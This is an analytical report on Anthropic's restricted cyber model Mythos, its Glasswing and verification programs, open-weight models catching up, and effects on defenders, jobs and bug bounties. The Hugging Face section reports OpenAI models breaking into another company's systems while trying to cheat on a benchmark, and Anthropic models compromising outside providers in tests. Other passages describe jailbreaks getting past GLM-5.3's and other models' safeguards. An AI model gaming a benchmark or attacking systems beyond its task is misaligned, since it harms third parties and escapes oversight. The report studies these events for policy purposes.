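The flaws credited directly to Anthropic explain little of the increase. If June and July had each matched the old monthly record of about 490, the 21 organizations would have published about 980 severe CVEs. They published about 4,050, which is 3,070 more. VulnCheck's 442 CVEs could account for at most about a seventh of that increase, and the real share must be smaller, because the 442 cover seven months, every level of severity and many projects outside Epoch AI's list. The rest must have come from other people, including Glasswing partners searching their own products, users of OpenAI's models and researchers working without AI.

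The rise also doesn't show whether the software has become safer. If companies are working through flaws that built up over years, the monthly count should eventually fall. If it stays high, the models may still be finding old flaws that earlier versions missed, or programmers may be adding new ones as fast as others remove them.

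## Does limiting access to vetted teams give defenders an advantage?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April to give defenders a head start. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Vetted defenders get a powerful model before attackers have an equal one.
2. They use the extra time to find and fix flaws that attackers would later have found with such a model.
3. Attackers therefore do less harm than if everyone had received the model on the same day.

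The extra time helps little unless defenders finish the repairs before it runs out. Suppose the maker of an infusion pump learns about a flaw in April, but hospitals don't install the fix until January. If criminals get an equally good model in September, they still have four months to use the flaw.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had one by late June, when its GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But OpenAI also restricted that model to vetted users, so attackers gained little from it. The date that matters to attackers is when they can get a comparable model that nobody filters or monitors.

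The most likely source is an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, run it on a private machine and train away its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw it. This summer AISI compared such models with closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reports that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

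Open Chinese models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some Chinese models were further behind. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and according to NIST the tests included an exploit-writing benchmark. The model scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

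On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped with the tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then let anyone download the model, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

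GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Glasswing was preparing for "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large jump, rating the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

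Broader tests show a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the same lag, an open model that matched Mythos Preview overall would have been expected in October or November.

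So overall cyber skill arrived only slightly sooner than Anthropic had forecast, but skill at writing exploits, which worried the company most, arrived months sooner.

The next candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training because it did not want an open model to push the frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Early benchmark results still suggested that the model might beat GLM-5.3 at writing exploits. China has proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities, which could slow the spread of such models if the rules cover open weights.

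Defenders with access to the newest closed models still have a lead. Lyptus Research measures how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that a model can do. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, that time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models are about 5.7 months behind. Open models can therefore manage tasks about half as long, and organizations that joined the CVP in October got better tools than GLM-5.3. But existing flaws don't become harder to find as open models improve, so by October attackers could search for many of the flaws that only Mythos Preview could find in April.

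### What attackers use AI for

*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) has the largest sample here, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic compared each user's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and scored the risk.

Two-thirds of the users (560) had Claude help them prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the users medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6%, while its use to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%.

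The number of techniques someone uses is now a weak sign of their skill. The least skilled users averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30, about as many as some medium-risk users, but got the maximum risk score because Claude did most of the work with little human input. Anthropic thinks a better sign of danger is the software that attackers build around a model so it can carry out the stages of an attack in sequence.

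These findings support the fear that a strong model would help unskilled attackers most. They are weaker evidence of a trend, because Anthropic sampled only people it had caught, and only accounts with enough detail to analyze. Some of the rise in risk could come from Anthropic getting better at spotting advanced attacks. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes some of the same results, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The sample can't show whether restricting Mythos reduced attacks, because it ends before Glasswing began. The operation against roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic reported in September shows that serious misuse continued, but one case can't show how common it was.

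Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals could gain a lot from models they run privately, because one person could direct a team of hacking agents through a whole break-in. If criminals switch to such models, Anthropic could record fewer attacks while the real number rises.

### The Hugging Face break-in

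Vetting users does not prevent a model from attacking someone on its own. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Together, the models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had compromised outside providers' systems several times during tests, though without finding or exploiting any complex flaws.

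AISI's tests in April left open how well such models would do against a real company, and the Hugging Face break-in partly answered that question. The break-in doesn't show that criminals could have done the same in July, because one of the two models was available only inside OpenAI. Restricting access to such models kept them from criminals but didn't protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's own experiment.

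### How a published fix helps attackers

A security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone who compares the FreeBSD code before and after the fix, for example, can see that the new version rejects overlong messages and infer that the old one didn't. The attacker still has to write the exploit, but no longer has to search the whole system for a flaw. Machines without the update remain open to attack.

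Writing the exploit used to take scarce expertise. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own when given 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code. These attacks turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. An attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

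By October an open model could do this with Firefox. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and the fastest attack took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the whole Firefox study cost more than $100,000. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

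In a test, the model took 12 to 48 hours to turn a published fix into a working exploit. Real attacks may take longer, since the attacker still has to lure people to a page that carries the exploit. But Firefox ships updates once a week. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after an update, users wait six days for it, and an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has four days to use it. A hospital that updates its medical devices twice a year could be exposed for months.

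A similar test on Chrome also cost about $100,000, but the attack failed. Ament and colleagues warn that an attack might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model.

For the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview in the spring, but at least one useful flaw remained in October, unless programmers had added it after that search. Defenders with early access to a strong model evidently do not remove every flaw that a weaker model can later exploit.

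Glasswing's success therefore also creates a risk. More discoveries lead to more patches, and when a patch is for software that people install, attackers can use it as a hint about the flaw it fixes. People who update quickly are probably safer as a result, but those who don't may be worse off. Fixes to private systems don't carry this risk, because outsiders never see them.

AI can speed up repairs, but in August it still often left them unfinished. Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026) reports a test of six models on 200 security tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a third of the repair tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed 31%. Failed repairs most often closed the reported hole but left a related one open. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the offensive tasks, completing a third of those too. Turing did not test a Mythos model, and the newest models probably do better at both kinds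 of task.

### Did the delay reduce harm?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted in early October that limiting access had made much difference. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, and pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He treated the warnings about open models as a testable prediction of unprecedented damage.

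A run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed a few weeks later and included GitLab, a service where programmers store code. Hackers were also suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" was too mild a word for the disruption.

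Neither September nor October settles the question. Lambert's account doesn't tie the October attacks to GLM-5.3, and criminals were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before AI could help them. The quiet September is also weak evidence about April, because defenders had by then spent almost five months fixing flaws, and a successful head start would have produced the same quiet.

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to secure their systems instead. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions for years, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, because AISI considers the gap between closed and open models useful as time to prepare. The stronger complaint is that many defenders did not use that time. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws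 Anthropic had reported to them.

### Defenders who are left out

Axios noted in June that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the best tools. A small testing firm may wait weeks for Red Team Access and then be turned down, while a criminal can start using GLM-5.3 today. Before August, the restrictions kept both attackers and unapproved defenders from freely using a Mythos-class model, but they have constrained attackers less since then.

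Anthropic responds by admitting more people, including individuals, and by offering Claude Security and OSS Scanner to others. These measures cover much of ordinary defence but leave out freelance testers who need to write exploits.

Such a tester can use an open model too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a critic, Papadatos, considers this overstated. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also argues that open models let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. But making open models more useful to outsiders also makes them more useful to criminals.

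Teams without access may also be at less of a disadvantage than it seems. In June, Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. The security company Aisle said its AI agents did better than Mythos in several tests. The disadvantage is probably greatest for people who need to write exploits or carry out long attacks, because the newest closed models are furthest ahead at those tasks.

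### The risk of leaks from a larger program

Each new member brings more accounts that someone could steal and more employees who could misuse them. Suppose that every member has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account. With 200 members, the chance of at least one such theft in a year is 63%:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With 1,000 members, the risk is over 99%. The true rate is unknown. Smaller members may have weaker security than Glasswing's first partners, so adding them could raise the risk faster than this.

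The CVP's login rules and monitoring are meant to make such thefts rarer and shorter. Anthropic can also cut off a stolen account, whereas nobody can recall GLM-5.3. A thief could use the model for a while but would not get its weights. Since August, a stolen account has given a thief only the advantage Claude has over the best open model.

That difference is still large for Red Team Access. Defense Access is a better tier to expand quickly, because its classifiers would still stop most of a thief's attacks. One company's vetting protects little if an attacker can get similar help elsewhere, and closed models at other companies may be easier targets than either tier. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. These are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. In Turing's test, Grok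 4.5 completed 26% of the offensive tasks, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.

### What evidence would decide the matter

Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on the April versions of programs that Glasswing members scanned. They could then check how many of the flaws it finds had been fixed by the end of August, and how many users had installed the fixes. If most of the flaws had been fixed and most users had installed the fixes, defenders used the head start well. Anyone could run this test on open-source software, but only the members could run it on their private code.

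Investigations of real attacks would show more about harm. For each flaw that attackers used, investigators would need to know whether a vetted team had found it earlier, when a patch came out, whether the victim had installed it, and which AI model, if any, the attacker used. If most victims had not installed an available patch, faster updates would do more good than tighter vetting. If attackers mostly used flaws that no defender had found, a longer head start or wider access might have helped.

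Comparing attacks on members and non-members would be less reliable, because Anthropic picked Glasswing's members for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets. A fairer comparison would be between similar organizations that joined in June and in October. To judge the risk of leaks, outsiders would need to know how many accounts in each tier were hijacked or misused, and how long each intruder had access before Anthropic noticed.

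## What do security professionals say about the expansion and their jobs?

Testers had complained since April that Claude blocked their work, and security companies had spent much of the spring lobbying for access to Mythos. The October merger addressed some of these complaints. The executives who commented on it that week were more interested in what happens after a model finds a flaw than in access.

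### Complaints about blocked work

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into the new safeguards in the month Anthropic released Opus 4.7. He argues that AI agents greatly speed up a red team by doing research and writing proof-of-concept code. He also cites a comment that intruders at the web company Vercel had moved with "surprising velocity". A red team without AI agents would struggle to imitate such attackers.

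The filters interrupt other work too. On 26 September, Opus 5.5 broke off an answer to Sebastian van de Meer, who runs a private technology blog in Germany, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. He explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. An analyst who asks for a summary of a server log might be blocked because the log contains an attacker's commands. Van de Meer accepted the handover as an intended safeguard, even if the classifier is sometimes wrong, and went through the CVP application the same day.

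Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that some legitimate security work would be caught.

Some companies that joined the first CVP think the default blocks are right. Escape, which sells AI-powered attack testing, says that asking a model to find a broken permission check and prove it exploitable amounts to describing an attack. It thinks public models should be cautious with such requests, and that vetting should be how professionals get to make them. Escape has an interest in this arrangement because it joined both Anthropic's program and OpenAI's within a month.

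Other members advertised their admission. In a press release carried by CIO Influence, *IRONSCALES Becomes First Email Security Vendor Verified Under Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, the email security company called itself the first vendor in its field to pass Anthropic's verification and claimed to have more advanced AI than attackers. The company could not have known the second claim was true, because the first CVP did not include Mythos and nobody has a full list of what attackers use.

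The October expansion also opened Mythos to small utilities and individual researchers. In June, when Anthropic was still choosing Glasswing's members itself, a researcher told IT Brew that it was "a huge, open question" how much people with fewer resources would benefit. A water company with one security employee can now get the model, but that employee still has to read the findings and arrange the repairs.

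The expansion only partly addresses Helton's complaint. A red teamer at a company with an Enterprise or API account can apply for the tier that lifted every block in Anthropic's test, but one who works alone can't.

### Anthropic and OpenAI as gatekeepers

Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argued in June that they now also compete on access to models, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers". By then, organizations had been lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that selective access suited the two AI companies commercially, since they could sell a dangerous product to approved customers while considering whether to go public.

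The security writer Bruce Schneier had already objected on public-interest grounds in mid-April. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he argued that a private company was deciding by itself whose infrastructure got defended first.

HackerOne's early access to Mythos 5 might worry its competitors. *HackerOne joins Anthropic cyber defence AI programme* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the company, which runs bug bounty programs for other businesses, joined Glasswing in July and began testing the model on its own infrastructure and products. Rival platforms outside Glasswing had no direct access to the model until at least October. If the tests went well, Anthropic's choice of HackerOne gave the company a head start of about three months.

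Anthropic also competes with some of the companies it admits. A company that wants to sell a scanner built on Mythos under the CVP needs approval from Anthropic, which sells a rival scanner, Claude Security. Products for automated penetration testing, which is Escape's line of business, could not get approval in December. Anthropic opened the program to products in order of risk, but that order also protects its own product from some competition, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the decision.

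The first of three replies to the gatekeeping complaint is that the October rules are fairer than the ones they replaced. Anyone can now apply, and Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". That helps a firm that knows it meets the criteria, but it helps less when Anthropic refuses a firm that thinks it qualifies, because Anthropic also judges the appeal.

That helps a firm that knows it meets the criteria, but it helps less when a firm thinks it qualifies and Anthropic refuses it, because Anthropic also judges the appeal.

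The second reply is that a company Anthropic refuses can use other models. Escape belongs to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs, which shows that OpenAI is a real alternative for at least some testers, and companies can use open models without anyone's permission.

The third is that Mythos may be less special than its reputation suggests. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, his complaint about gatekeeping is weaker, because a company without Mythos could find the same flaws with another model. Anthropic's later tests partly support him, since Mythos 5.1 found flaws about as often as Opus 5 did. But Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting them, so the gatekeeping probably matters more to companies that attack systems for a living than to those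 that review code.

### Individuals and foreign teams

The limit on individuals affects freelance testers most. In July, before the merger, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that some security researchers were leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese, because the American filters blocked their work. Begeek considered this bad for security in general. The report can't show how common this was, but the October rules give a freelancer who writes exploits little reason to return.

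Anthropic's caution about freelancers has a plausible basis. A company has a registration, a reputation and someone who authorizes each test, while a freelancer may have only a passport and a convincing explanation. The drawback is that Anthropic treats an independent researcher with twenty years of published work like a beginner.

The dispute over American approval goes back to the export controls of June. More than 100 security experts, including people at Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, 2026). They called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and argued that taking good tools from defenders would help America's adversaries. Many used AI models for security audits and training, so they had a professional stake in the outcome.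 Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

OpenAI disliked the process too. At first it could offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved, and it said this should not become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was arguing in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that power over access had passed from the AI companies to the government.

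David Sacks, an investor who co-leads a White House advisory council on technology, gave the other side. He told reporters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. A company that describes its product that way can fairly expect officials to take an interest, but that doesn't mean they should choose its customers.

Foreign teams have much less to object to under the October rules, because the government reviews applicants only for Specialized Access. Secure ISS, a wholly Australian-owned security firm, had already joined the earlier CVP. But a foreign team that tests power grids still needs US government approval, and another order like June's could affect every tier.

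### Finding flaws or fixing them

The day after the merger, three executives told Todd that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. All three run or work for companies that sell other kinds of protection.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells decoys that lure intruders, took the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that discovery "was never the real bottleneck". He recommended pairing discovery with defences built into the design of a network. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, which deals with threats from insiders, said the number is low because attackers want a flaw they can reach, at a reasonable cost, in a system worth entering, and most flaws fail to meet at least one of those conditions.

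Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, which protects companies' AI systems, was more careful. She didn't want to wait for an attack before fixing a flaw, but she didn't accept a large number of flaws as proof of value either. In her view, a flaw's priority depends on where it is. The same bug might need fixing tonight in a hospital's public patient portal but could wait a month in a lab machine with no outside connection.

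Kelley's position fits the evidence best. Varadarajan's inference is weaker, because patching flaws quickly would also keep exploitation low. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, which Todd cites, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. That rate of 1.3% is about the same as for vulnerabilities in general, so it is weak evidence of whether AI discovery is worthwhile.

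The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites warnings from 1Password and Veracode that AI-written patches can also create new risks. It reports that roughly 44% of code-generation tasks introduced such a risk. That figure covers generated code in general, so the rate for security patches may differ. Veracode sells tools that check code, so it benefits when customers distrust code.

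Checking whether a flaw is real is becoming less of a human job. Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, ran its tool Athena with Mythos for six hours on one open-source project. Athena validated more than a dozen flaws, most of which let a stranger run code on the machine without logging in, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). A team that receives such a list can skip much of the checking and start on repairs, which may take far longer than Athena's run.

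### Will AI replace analysts and testers?

Analysts and testers spend much of their time finding flaws, confirming them, ranking them and showing what an attacker could do. Models can now do a good deal of each, which is the basis for the argument that they could replace people. HackerOne is testing Mythos 5 on this work, including whether it can confirm that a flaw is exploitable and rank findings by their effect on the business. If one tester with AI agents can do the work of three, a company might keep only one of them.

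Junior staff look most exposed to automation. Beginners often start by sorting alerts and checking reports, and learn from this which problems matter. The judgement Kelley describes is harder to automate because it takes knowledge of a particular company's systems. But companies that stopped hiring beginners would eventually run short of people with that judgement.

The opposing case is that more findings make more work. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the curl project fixed more vulnerabilities in the first three months of the year than in all of either of the two previous years. Only about one report in ten described a vulnerability, but most of the others were real bugs, and people had to read them all. Anthropic's own reviewers also fell far behind.

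AI can both increase the number of findings and reduce the time each one takes, and the number of jobs depends on which effect is larger. Suppose ten analysts handle 1,000 findings a year at 15 hours each, or 15,000 hours of work, and AI raises the number of findings to 4,000. If AI also cuts the time per finding to three hours, the work shrinks to 12,000 hours, enough for eight analysts. If the time falls only to six hours, the work grows to 24,000 hours and the company needs sixteen.

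The company may not hire the other six, though. It could ignore the minor findings or pass them on, as Anthropic did when it sent unreviewed reports to maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders of infrastructure and open-source software are severely short of resources, a problem that more findings do not fix.

This evidence covers tasks and workloads, not security vacancies, entry-level posts or layoffs, so it can't isolate the effect of AI on employment in the field. National job figures would be a poor substitute. Hiring of young office workers can fall because of interest rates or budget cuts, and security hiring may not follow the wider trend, since a wave of new flaws gives companies a reason to spend more on security.

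A better test would compare changes in junior and senior hiring at security teams that gained access to a Mythos-class model with changes at similar teams that did not. Even then, the companies that apply first may already have been growing.

### Bug bounties

Bounty hunters have no salary to rely on while this gets settled. A program usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so a tool that everyone has can increase the number of reports without increasing anyone's income. Suppose a hunter used to submit 20 valid reports a year, four of which someone else had already reported. At $500 for each of the other 16, the hunter earned $8,000. With AI, the hunter submits 60, but other people using AI have already reported 50 of them, so the hunter earns $5,000 for three times as many reports.

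Anthropic says duplicates are becoming more common, but that doesn't show how payments have changed. Total payouts might still rise if companies offered more for flaws that models miss.

AI companies can compete for this money. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Octane AI received $50,000 for finding a serious flaw in an audit contest for Fusaka, an upgrade to the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Human researchers also took part. A single award can't show whether human researchers are earning less than before. To show that, bounty platforms would have to publish how much they pay in total, how many people share it, and how much goes to companies with automated tools.

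The CVP's rules could give companies a further advantage over individual bug hunters in this competition. When a software maker wants a working exploit, a company with Red Team Access can have Claude write it, while an individual hunter will usually have to write it by hand or use an open model.
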